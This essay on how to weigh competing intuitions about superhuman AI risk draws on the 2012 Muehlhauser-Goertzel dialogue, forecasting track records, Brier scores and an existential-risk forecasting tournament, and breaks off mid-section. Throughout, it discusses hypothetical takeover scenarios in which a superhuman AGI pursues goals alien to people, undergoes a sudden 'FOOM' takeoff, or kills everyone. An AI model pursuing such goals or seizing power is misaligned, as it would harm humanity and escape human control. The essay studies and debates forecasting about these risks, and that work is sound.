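# How to weigh competing intuitions about superhuman AI when neither side has decisive evidence

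## Strong intuitions, weak arguments and no decisive test

Some disputes about superhuman artificial intelligence come down to intuitions, meaning judgements that seem true to people who cannot fully explain why. Both sides are much more confident than their written arguments alone would support, and nobody has a test that both would accept as final. Epistemology, the part of philosophy that deals with knowledge and evidence, addresses what to believe in that situation.

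Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel had a dispute of this kind in writing between January and May 2012, and the first half appeared as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's. Goertzel chaired Novamente, an AGI company, and was building an AGI system called OpenCog. Muehlhauser began with six points that he thought they both accepted, including that AGI is likely this century, that it is a potential existential risk, and that good results will take careful effort.

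Muehlhauser held that a superhuman AGI would almost certainly optimize the world for something other than what people want, because human wants are complex and fragile and people are confused about them. He expected it to keep its original goal and to be extremely good at achieving it. Goertzel's intuition was that a machine with a roughly human-like mind and friendly-looking goals would turn out benevolent if people raised it with care and made it part of society. He also doubted that a very intelligent system would stay devoted to a pointless goal, such as reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse.

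In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010), Goertzel defined the institute's "Scary Idea" as the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI will very probably bring the human race to an involuntary end. As he reconstructed the argument, an AGI without a provably friendly design will probably improve itself very fast, and the resulting superhuman system, like the vast majority of possible minds, will probably have values too far from human ones for it to keep humans around. Goertzel thought this made sense if one accepted the premises, but he did not accept them. Muehlhauser conceded in March 2012 that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea that satisfied him.

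In his closing message, Goertzel called intuition a "puppet-master" that pulls the strings of reason, and wrote that on both sides "reason is far weaker than intuition". Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and AI, quoted the message in *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* (2012). Goertzel wrote that people at the institute felt strongly that AGI would be a catastrophe, but could defend only the claim that superhuman AGI "might plausibly kill everyone". He likewise felt strongly that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and turn out well, but could fully argue only that this seemed plausible.

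The two defensible claims do not conflict, since a superhuman AGI might kill everyone and a well-raised OpenCog might also be benevolent. A commenter under Dai's post pointed out that if "might" means only that the probability is not zero, everyone agrees, and the real question is how high the probability is. The two men had little except their intuitions to answer that question.

Weak arguments hindered the institute more than they hindered Goertzel. He observed that a rough intuition is often enough to start a large project, while banning someone else's project takes an ironclad argument or a good deal of hysteria. He could therefore keep building OpenCog on a hunch, but the institute needed more than that to stop him.

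### Dai's question

Dai asked what people should do about a disagreement like this, whether they are participants who hold one of the rival intuitions or bystanders who may have no strong intuition of their own but must still decide what to believe.

He guessed that bystanders already have a method, even if they do not notice using it. They estimate how reliable each party's intuitions are likely to be, then form a probabilistic mixture of the two positions. If a bystander trusts both parties equally, and one says 90% while the other says 10%, a simple average gives 50%, though there are other ways to combine them. To estimate reliability, bystanders can consider the mental process that probably produced the intuition, how many people hold it, and how accurate each person's earlier intuitions were.

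Dai wrote that, if nothing better is available, bystanders should deliberately consider this information as well as the arguments. Participants could help by volunteering facts that bear on their own reliability. For important decisions, they could also pretend to be bystanders and act on "reliability-adjusted" intuitions instead of their raw ones. He offered this tentatively and ended by asking whether it was a good idea.

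A bystander who looks only at the arguments gets very little out of them. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen broke the case for a runaway growth of machine intelligence into steps and asked what probability a reasonable person could give each one. For the step in which AI bootstraps itself, given the step before, he allowed 0.1 to 0.9. A higher figure would ignore the chance of a bottleneck that nobody yet understands, and a lower one would require deep insight into why bootstrapping is impossible. For the next step he allowed 0.2 to 0.9. Together, these ranges give the two steps a joint probability between 2% and 81%, which is wide enough to include the views of nearly everyone who has argued about the subject.

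A commenter under Dai's post divided the task of estimating reliability into three parts: an outside view of each party, an outside view of each intuition, and a probabilistic graph for each party that connects the intuitions with the arguments. An outside view is a judgement based on how similar cases, people or predictions have turned out, while an inside view is based on the details of the case itself. For example, someone taking an inside view might examine OpenCog's design to see whether it could learn to care about people, while someone taking an outside view might ask how often AGI developers have been right about their own projects. The set of similar cases is called the reference class, and the answer can depend heavily on who picks it.

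The person and the intuition should be judged separately, because someone with an excellent record of predictions may have a hunch of a kind that usually fails. The graph is for a different problem, double counting. If a single hunch produced all five of a person's arguments, a bystander may learn little more from them than from the hunch alone. If the arguments came first and the intuition is what remains of them, they should be checked on their own merits. The commenter wanted to know how the intuitions had led to the arguments, and whether any of the arguments had led to the intuitions.

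The same commenter doubted that arguing for longer would help much, citing a debate about a sudden takeoff in machine intelligence between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute. The commenter thought the debate was unreasonably long, and both men seemed to leave it with their intuitions fairly intact.

Reliability is how well a person's or a process's judgements of a given kind match what turns out to be true. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match frequencies. About 70% of the claims to which a calibrated person gives 70% come true. Someone who is right four times in five but always claims 99% certainty has fairly good judgement but is badly calibrated, and a bystander who knows this can read the 99% as 80% and still learn something. Someone who says "50%" to every yes-or-no question can be perfectly calibrated, if half the answers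 are yes, but gives no useful information. Goertzel's remark about confidence that exceeds the arguments for it is a reason to worry about calibration on both sides, but it doesn't settle whose judgement is more reliable.

### What an intuition can be evidence of

Dai's proposal assumes that an intuition can be evidence of something besides the state of mind of the person who has it. Philosophers regularly rely on this assumption. In *A Defense of Intuitions*, Liao (2008) says that they often appeal to intuitions when they run out of arguments. He also says that a philosopher who finds that others have different intuitions must investigate whether the conflict is genuine and, if so, who is mistaken.

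In *More Intuition Mongering* (2013), Moti Mizrahi argues that appeals to intuition are generally weak because intellectual intuition yields incompatible verdicts on the same cases, and because the step from "it seems so to her" to "it is so" is unreliable. He holds that agreement among the relevant experts is necessary for a strong appeal to intuition, but not sufficient. If the experts on superhuman AI can be identified at all, both intuitions in the 2012 dialogue fail that standard.

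The point about incompatible verdicts is correct about intuition in general, but it doesn't much help a bystander decide which of two particular people to trust. If two people contradict each other on a series of yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is right each time, so their success rates must average 50%. That average is the same even if one person is right 95% of the time and the other 5%.

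Liao's first step, checking that the conflict is genuine, is easy to skip. Another commenter under Dai's post complained that some readers of the dialogue had misunderstood Goertzel's view. A popular comment described him as believing that arbitrary AGIs would end up friendly to humans. He did not believe this, so anyone who weighed that intuition against the institute's was not weighing his.

Kaj Sotala's *Intuitive differences* (2009) suggests how an intuition could carry evidence that its owner is unable to produce. It came out of an argument with a friend that kept going in circles. Sotala eventually saw that they had opposite intuitions about models. He felt that people can generally understand a phenomenon well enough to build a flexible model of it, after which special cases are routine to add. She felt that some phenomena are too complex for this, so that adapting the model to a special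 case takes almost as much work as building it did. Until then, neither had consciously known that they held these views.

On Sotala's account no particular piece of evidence supports such an intuition. It is a pattern that the mind has extracted from what must be hundreds of cases, most of them long forgotten. He guessed that writing out the evidence for just one of the two would take at least a hundred pages, and that reading them might only make each side surer of itself, since each would interpret the material in the light of what it already believed. He also noted that both intuitions could be right about different classes of things, which makes the question one of how widely each applies. (His advice to the disputants themselves follows from this picture.)

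If this is right, we should expect a person with excellent intuition to give weak arguments for it. One commenter gave the example of a carpenter who can judge the strength of a piece from long experience of working with wood, but can't recall any single experience that would convey that judgement to someone else. Another commenter described Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford, in which people tapped out the rhythm of a well-known song and a listener tried to name it. The tappers, who heard the tune in their heads, thought they were getting the song across half the time, but the listeners heard only taps and named it one time in forty.

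A third commenter called Sotala's view "overly rosy" for assuming that most intuitions come from admissible evidence and competent updating. This is a good objection, and Sotala partly conceded it. He replied that even an intuition formed from a couple of observations and plenty of confirmation bias would be hard to correct later. That is no doubt true, but it only explains why such disputes last, and gives a bystander no reason to think that the intuitions contain much evidence.

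The gap that Goertzel noticed is therefore ambiguous. Someone with a strong intuition and a weak argument may be drawing on a large stock of forgotten experience, or may never have had that experience. That person cannot tell which by introspection, and an observer cannot tell from the quality of the argument. This is the best case for Dai's proposal, because facts about the process and the track record might distinguish the two possibilities.

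The generous reading is harder to accept for superhuman AI. One reader of Sotala's post pointed out that unrepresentative experience produces flawed intuitions, and that even someone with well-rounded experience will go wrong if the problem is atypical. Neither Muehlhauser nor Goertzel had ever dealt with a superhuman machine the way a carpenter has handled wood, so their intuitions came from somewhere else. A commenter in Dai's thread noted that a trained mathematician's intuition often draws unconsciously on years of work on similar problems, while people have little such experience with AGI.

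A bystander also can't just defer to whoever has the more relevant background, because which background is more relevant depends on the question in dispute. Much of Sotala's intuition came from mathematics and computer science, while his friend cited medicine and biology. Sotala was tempted to think his own fields were the better guide because they study models of every kind, but that follows only if general models adapt easily to particular domains, which was what he and his friend disagreed about. The 2012 dialogue has a similar problem. Whether experience of building AI programs or the theory of ideal decision-makers is the better guide depends on whether a superhuman AGI will resemble those programs or an ideal decision-maker, and Goertzel doubted that "optimizing" was even a useful description of what such a machine would do.

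### Predictions and norms

Some intuitions shouldn't be judged by their reliability. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* distinguishes intuitions that people use to predict facts about the world or their own later opinions from intuitions that express how compelling they find a norm. A chess grandmaster's feeling that a position favours White is a good predictor, unlike a beginner's, because grandmasters have studied many positions and had steady feedback from wins and losses. The sense that quantum superposition cannot be right is weak evidence against quantum mechanics, because medium-sized objects shaped people's intuitions about physics.

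The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) opens with the example that a fully rational person does not believe both a claim and its negation. Most readers will find that this seems true, and it would be bizarre to tell them that the intuition is unreliable because they have never visited a world with a different logic. They are endorsing a standard, so Dai's method, which relies on track records, has little evidence to use.

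The claim that a superintelligence would not pursue a stupid goal can be a value judgment or a prediction, and it shifted from the first to the second during the dialogue. In January 2012 Goertzel called the Mickey Mouse goal stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and said that this was his intuitive feeling. As a value judgment, this means that the goal is worthless, and hardly anyone would disagree. By March he was predicting that a highly intelligent system that could interact freely with the universe and revise its own top-level goals would be very unlikely to end up with that one. He may be right, but the goal's worthlessness supports his prediction only with a further premise, such as that a highly intelligent mind would recognize what is worthwhile and change what it pursues as a result. Goertzel said openly that he had no rigorous argument. People who are justifiably almost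 certain that the goal is worthless may become just as certain of the prediction without good reason.

Normative realists, who think there are truths about what is good or rational, may resist the distinction because they take a normative intuition to be a predictor of the normative truth. But they still need the extra premise about what a machine would do once it grasped that truth.

The claim can also be made true purely by definition. A commenter on *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* argued that the second class of intuitions is semantic, a matter of knowing what one's words mean. The post's author replied that a person who understands "bad" and cannot see why suffering is bad makes a normative error, unlike a person who cannot see why bachelors are unmarried. Whoever is right, definitions did matter in the 2012 exchange between Goertzel and Muehlhauser. Goertzel had defined intelligence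 as achieving complex goals in complex environments, and Muehlhauser preferred "efficient cross-domain optimization". Muehlhauser pointed out that the Mickey Mouse goal is not the opposite of intelligent on either definition. Redefining intelligence to exclude stupid goals would make the claim true, but the claim would then imply nothing about how a powerful machine would behave.

The institute's side has to be careful with the same step. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) support the conclusion that human values are complex and difficult to specify with a series of "intuition pumps" from moral philosophy, which are thought experiments that draw out an intuition. They then survey evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics. A reader who recoils from an imagined future is expressing a norm, and because the reader is human, the reaction is also fair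 evidence about human values. It is much weaker evidence about how an AGI would turn out after engineers had built and trained it, which was the subject of the dispute with Goertzel.

### What "no evidence" means

There is relevant evidence about superhuman AI, but none that both sides accept as decisive.

A commenter in Dai's thread proposed simple tests on existing AIs, humans and animals. They would measure how often properly raised people or animals become benevolent, how often AI tools already act in ways that are not benevolent, and how well attempts to pass values from one species or system to another succeed. The commenter admitted that one could always object that none of these is an AGI. Goertzel can credit the upbringing if a carefully raised system behaves well for years, and blame it if the system behaves badly. The institute can answer that a well-behaved system was too weak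 to do anything else, and can cite bad behavior as a warning. AI systems have become far more capable since 2012, so there is much more to observe, but both sides can keep giving these replies as long as the systems people can study fall short of the one they are arguing about.

Evidence can be useful without settling a question, as an example from mathematics in the thread shows. One participant asked whether anyone can justify the belief that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is free of contradiction without relying on intuition. Another answered that there are other grounds, some of them weak. Mathematicians have long proved theorems from the axioms without meeting a contradiction, and they know roughly how to look for one from naive set theory, an earlier system that did contain contradictions. Nearly everyone who has thought about the question shares the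 intuition that the axioms are consistent. Gerhard Gentzen also proved their consistency from assumptions that are in some respects much weaker.

The commenter then compared this with AGI. The long run of work without a contradiction was something like having one functional AGI and watching it for a short time, which nobody in 2012 could do. Far fewer people had thought about AGI, and they had not arrived at the same intuition. The commenter could think of no counterpart to Gentzen's proof.

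## Judging the person by past predictions

Dai suggested that bystanders check how accurate each person's earlier intuitions were. People who pick examples from memory tend to remember the ones that suit them, so a fair bystander has to choose a rule for collecting predictions before reading them, such as taking every testable forecast in a single book. The bystander then scores the predictions against what happened and asks whether skill at those questions should carry over to the disputed one.

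The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its simplest form it is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where n is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability that the person gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Confident errors are expensive, since a 90% forecast adds 0.01 to the sum if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, because anyone can do well by predicting that the sun will rise.

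Suppose someone makes five predictions at 80% and four come true. Each hit adds 0.04 and the miss adds 0.64, for an average Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). If they had claimed 99% each time, the same results would have given a worse score of 0.196 because of the overconfidence. If one more of the 80% predictions had failed, the score would have been 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time.

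A bystander can't learn much about someone's judgment from five predictions. If a good judge gets 80% of bold calls right and a poor one gets 50%, the good judge has about a 41% chance of getting exactly four out of five right, and the poor judge about 16%. That record is therefore about 2.6 times as likely for a good judge as for a poor one, and a bystander who started at even odds would end up only 72% confident that the person is a good judge. If a stricter scorer counted one of the four hits as a miss, the record would be about 1.5 times as likely for a poor judge as for a good one.

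Sixteen correct predictions out of twenty would give a ratio of about 47 to 1, but hardly anyone has made twenty bold, unambiguous predictions about AI that can already be checked. The calculation also assumes that the predictions are independent. Five forecasts that all follow from one hunch about the speed of AI progress provide less evidence than five independent ones.

### Goertzel

Dai tried the method on Goertzel in the comments on his own post. He pointed to an article in which Goertzel described running an AGI company with more than 100 employees during the dot-com boom. By Dai's account, Goertzel thought the company had been close to success when the bubble burst. Dai considered this unrealistic, given that human-level AGI still seemed far off in 2012, and he saw no reason to think Goertzel's intuitions were much better than the institute's. The commenter he was arguing with agreed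 that Goertzel's understanding had fallen short, but thought this reflected even worse on the institute, since Goertzel's intuitions at least came from working on a real system.

Goertzel's belief about 2001 was never tested directly. He thought his company would have succeeded if its money had lasted, but it ran out. Dai had to judge the belief by how other people's attempts fared over the following decade. His judgement looks safe today, because the most capable systems of 2026 used far more computing power than any company had in 2001.

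OpenCog hasn't reached human-level intelligence in the fourteen years since the dialogue, and the developers of today's leading systems did not build on it. The hunch Goertzel described in 2012 had no deadline, so it hasn't failed as a forecast. But OpenCog's record is what we would expect if he tends to overestimate how close his own designs are to AGI.

I think a bystander can fairly draw that conclusion about his optimism as a builder. But his dispute with Muehlhauser was about whether a carefully raised AGI would turn out benevolent, and OpenCog has never been capable enough to test that.

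### Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky is the obvious person to examine on the institute's side. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to develop and popularize concern about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want. By 2022 he was saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky on this no more than to any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time.

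Garfinkel gave six examples and described the first two as fairly clear-cut. In an essay he finished in about 1999, when he was around twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team would build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute also worked on a new programming language, Flare, for building it. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language could realistically handle.

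The 2001 prediction is very similar to Goertzel's. At about the same time, both men thought their own teams were close to building AGI, and both were wrong. This mistake is a reason to distrust each man's confidence in his own projects, but it barely helps a bystander choose between them, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Other examples on Garfinkel's list are harder to use. In two of them, he accuses Yudkowsky of overrating an argument. One is the early case for AI risk. Yudkowsky recalls that it led him to put the chance of doom at around 50%. The other is a family of "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. Someone who finds these arguments sound will see no error, and Garfinkel tells readers who reject his criticisms of the early case to disregard that example. This is a problem for bystanders, who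 turned to track records because they couldn't judge the arguments.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his list and that he expected a full survey to look better for Yudkowsky. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. He considered the selection fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. That may be a good reason to publish a list of misses, but without knowing how many bold predictions Yudkowsky made in total, readers can't tell whether two failures make his record poor or excellent.

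In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel explained that he had meant the examples to match the main "animating predictions" behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career. This rule would be much better if he had fixed it in advance and applied it to other people, including Goertzel. Even then, one career includes only a handful of such predictions, and the most recent is the belief in dispute.

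An AI safety researcher objected in the comments that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and argued that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made big claims. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that people mainly defer to others to decide which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been one of the best in the world at supplying such ideas. As evidence, the researcher cited how far the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do good by careful reasoning, had moved toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. I find this evidence weak, because persuading people doesn't show that a prediction was right.

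Garfinkel did not dispute that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, but answered that whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight is a separate question. He said it matters in practice whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%.

The researcher then proposed correcting Yudkowsky's numbers for overconfidence while still giving his worldview a lot of weight. Suppose Yudkowsky assigns a 90% probability to the claims behind his research and everyone else assigns 10%. Halving his figure and giving it 30% of the weight yields 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. This is only twice the others' estimate, and the researcher thought that a factor of two seldom changes a funding decision in such an uncertain field. Another commenter gave an example in which using the uncorrected number makes a large difference. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a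 deadly pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one world in 10,000, but if the probability is below 50%, the value of that work falls by less than half.

I think Garfinkel's distinction is the right one for the dispute between Goertzel and the institute. Yudkowsky deserves a lot of credit for getting people to see the risk, but a bystander can't use that to judge whether its probability is 5% or 95%.

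### Scoring the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

A scorer can avoid some cherry-picking by taking every prediction from one document, and can get a baseline by comparing two people who disagreed in it. The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky allows both. It began in 2008 and was about what Yudkowsky calls "FOOM", in which one AI's abilities jump far ahead of everything else within hours or weeks. The collected volume is more than 700 pages long and includes a live debate from 2011 and later essays.

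In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the blogger 1a3orn (2023) searched the two men's debate for predictions on which strong evidence had since come in. For each one, 1a3orn asked whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened. Five of the predictions were relatively easy to judge.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
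| Which will come first, AI or emulations of scanned human brains? | Emulations, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Will different AIs find it easy to share what they have learned? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help other projects much? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |

The question about computing power was probably the most important of the five. In the debate, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Modern deep learning took off in 2012, when researchers ran a neural network on graphics processors, which let them make it much larger. The computing power developers used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020. Someone who believed Yudkowsky would have found this very surprising.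 Garfinkel reached a similar verdict and added that Hanson's emphasis on data had also held up better.

1a3orn thought that Hanson had done a little better, on a small sample, and could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win. I would put even less weight on the count. If the better judge wins 60% of such disputes, three wins to two favours Hanson by only 1.5 to 1. Two of his three wins are also nearly the same, since 1a3orn says that the question about improvements mirrors the one about sharing what AIs have learned. Counting them as one win would make the score two all.

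A scorer could just as easily add a point for Yudkowsky. Hanson also said in the debate that AIs able to use Cyc should arrive well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. This was clearly wrong, since large language models learn from ordinary writing. The scorer can count it as a new failure or as part of the Cyc failure.

1a3orn found some questions harder to call, and the verdict on these depends almost entirely on which evidence is chosen. For example, Hanson thought that an AI would need much of accumulated human knowledge, while Yudkowsky thought that the right architecture could do without most of it. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as support. Hanson replied that it was very weak evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to progress quickly without such knowledge. GPT-4, a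 much more general system, learned from a large share of everything people have written, which seems to favor Hanson's view. 1a3orn was unsure which kind of program mattered more for the future of general intelligence, and so sided with neither man on this question.

Yudkowsky has also said that GPT-3, an earlier language model, vindicated him. He says he had argued in the debate that an AI's abilities would generalize across domains, as when humans design cars without a special part of the brain for it. 1a3orn searched the volume for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky did say there that only a few insights separated existing AI from human-level AI. GPT-3 can count as a hit if he meant that simple systems will go far, but it is probably a miss if he meant that progress will come from a few big discoveries, since recent progress has come mostly from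 many small refinements and a great deal of computing power.

People can score even a direct quotation in different ways. Garfinkel reports that Yudkowsky, when pressed, called it at least plausible that economic output could rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. The exchange, given in a footnote, shows that Hanson had brought up the number and that Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except for the final stretch, after the AI has nanotechnology. He expected some years of work before that point. Garfinkel maintains that the prediction is extreme on any reading, which is true, but someone scoring only the summary would record a different forecast from the one Yudkowsky made.

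Readers of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* raised the same kind of complaint on Hanson's behalf, and one suspected that he would not accept some of the predictions under his name. Another compared the exercise to astrology, where the skill is in writing things that will later look correct. For this reader, a prediction fails if people still seriously dispute how it turned out after its time has passed, and a good part of the debate fails that test. Also, none of the five easy questions is about whether a FOOM will happen, which was what the two men were arguing about.

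### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers can avoid such arguments by writing the questions and the scoring rules before anyone makes a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, did so on a large scale in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) explains that the tournament brought together specialists in the risks and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters, forecast alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade one another.

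Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) gives the two main definitions used in the questions. A catastrophe was an event that killed more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organizers mostly paid for other things, such as persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of intermediate events and correct guesses about what other participants would say.

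The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds during months of discussion, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

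The groups' failure to converge is striking because each had a claim to be the more reliable one and each knew what the other thought. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that it would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence as ideal reasoners do. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when a wrong forecast won't embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others would be.

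Neither group was an ideal sample of its kind. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with. At least one participant said he wasn't a superforecaster, though the organizers apparently counted him as one.

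The numbers may also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered extinction questions as odds instead of percentages gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower. In the comments under its announcement, a Forecasting Research Institute employee guessed that the effect would be smaller for participants, since most of the experts already had well-considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much weaker effect could still matter, because the gap between 3% and 0.38% is less than one order of magnitude.

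Waiting won't settle which group was right about extinction. Alexander points out that humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly favour an extinction forecast of 0.4% over one of 3%. The two forecasts give survival probabilities of 99.6% and 97%, a likelihood ratio of less than 1.03 to 1. Only extinction would clearly favour the experts, and it would leave hardly anybody to score the forecasts. Any useful track record therefore has to come from other questions.

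By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three well-known AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave what actually happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%.

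The four results don't show that the experts understand AI better or that we should therefore accept their view of the risk. The results are far from independent, because all four reflect the fact that AI improved faster than nearly everyone expected. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

Results from other fields also suggest a less flattering explanation, that experts simply expected more of technology than superforecasters did. Experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Higher expectations brought experts closer to the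 truth when progress was fast and took them further from it when progress was slow. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants in both groups did no better than two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than the trend rule.

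Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, which is the most important finding for Dai's proposal. The most accurate participants were neither consistently more nor consistently less worried about AI than the least accurate. A bystander who hoped to find the good forecasters and copy their view of extinction would have learned very little. The 38 questions may be too few to reveal a relationship, because a noisy measure of skill pulls any correlation towards zero. But the Forecasting Research Institute says that the data so far provide limited evidence about whose long-run judgements are most credible.

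The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes as a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. So people still seem to be making the mistake they made in 2022, at least about capabilities. A bystander should probably expect more progress than the median expert does, but that doesn't mean the median expert is also too relaxed about what advanced AI will do.

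### Forecasting capabilities and forecasting conduct

Alexander roughly divides the path to extinction by AI into three steps: people build human-level AI, it wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. Benchmark forecasts are mostly relevant to the first step. Muehlhauser thought he and Goertzel already agreed on that step, so a perfect record of forecasting benchmarks would do little to settle their dispute.

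The first step seems not to have been the main source of disagreement in the tournament either. When the organizers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI rose from 0.38% to only 1%, still well below the experts' 3%. The participants who were most and least concerned about AI also agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people make similar predictions for the next few years, we can't use the results to decide which of them to believe about the end of the century.

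The skills involved are different as well. To forecast a benchmark, people can look at several years of scores and extend the line, and they soon find out whether they were right. Superforecasters earned their reputation in similar conditions, on questions that resolved within about two years. Nobody has a series of past superhuman systems to extend, and nobody has ever received feedback on a forecast about one. (Superforecasters may have more to offer on the third step, since whether people would lose a struggle with a hostile AI depends partly on politics and war.)

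A record on capabilities does matter when someone's view of what AI will do depends on how they expect it to develop. Garfinkel argues that the classic case for AI risk relied on a very sudden takeoff, which would give one system a decisive advantage over everyone else. Yudkowsky expected such a takeoff partly because he thought a small team with a few insights and little computing power could set it off. He was wrong about the computing power, so a bystander has good reason to lower the probability of disaster by that route. His error is much less relevant to his separate claim that a superhuman AGI, however it arrives, would probably not want what people want.

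Overconfidence may also carry over from one subject to another more than accuracy does. If people have been nearly certain of several dramatic claims about technology and some of these have failed, they are probably too certain about other things as well. Yudkowsky and Goertzel have each had a failure of this kind, which is a reason to discount both Yudkowsky's 99% and Goertzel's strong feeling about OpenCog. Doing so makes the bystander less sure but doesn't favour either man much.

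Predictions about how AI systems behave would be more relevant than predictions about how well they perform on tests, but the tournament's AI questions that have resolved so far concern benchmarks and other measures of progress. The next group resolves in 2030. Its main AI questions are whether AGI exists by then, how much American firms spend on computer research, and how many people in rich countries are still in the labour force.

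## Judging the intuition by the record of others like it

Hardly anyone has made enough relevant predictions for a bystander to judge that person by their own record. The bystander can get a larger sample by asking how similar intuitions have turned out, no matter who had them. Intuitions may be similar because they come from the same kind of training, like an engineer's feel for what a machine will do, or because they have the same content, like the belief that the world is about to change completely.

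### When experience makes intuition reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitive judgements were wrong. Gary Klein, another psychologist, studied people whose intuitions worked, such as the commanders of fire crews. They expected to disagree about experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, even if the expert can't name them. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

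Chess meets both conditions, since players get steady feedback and the position on the board largely determines which moves are good. Masters learn to recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which takes about ten years of serious play.

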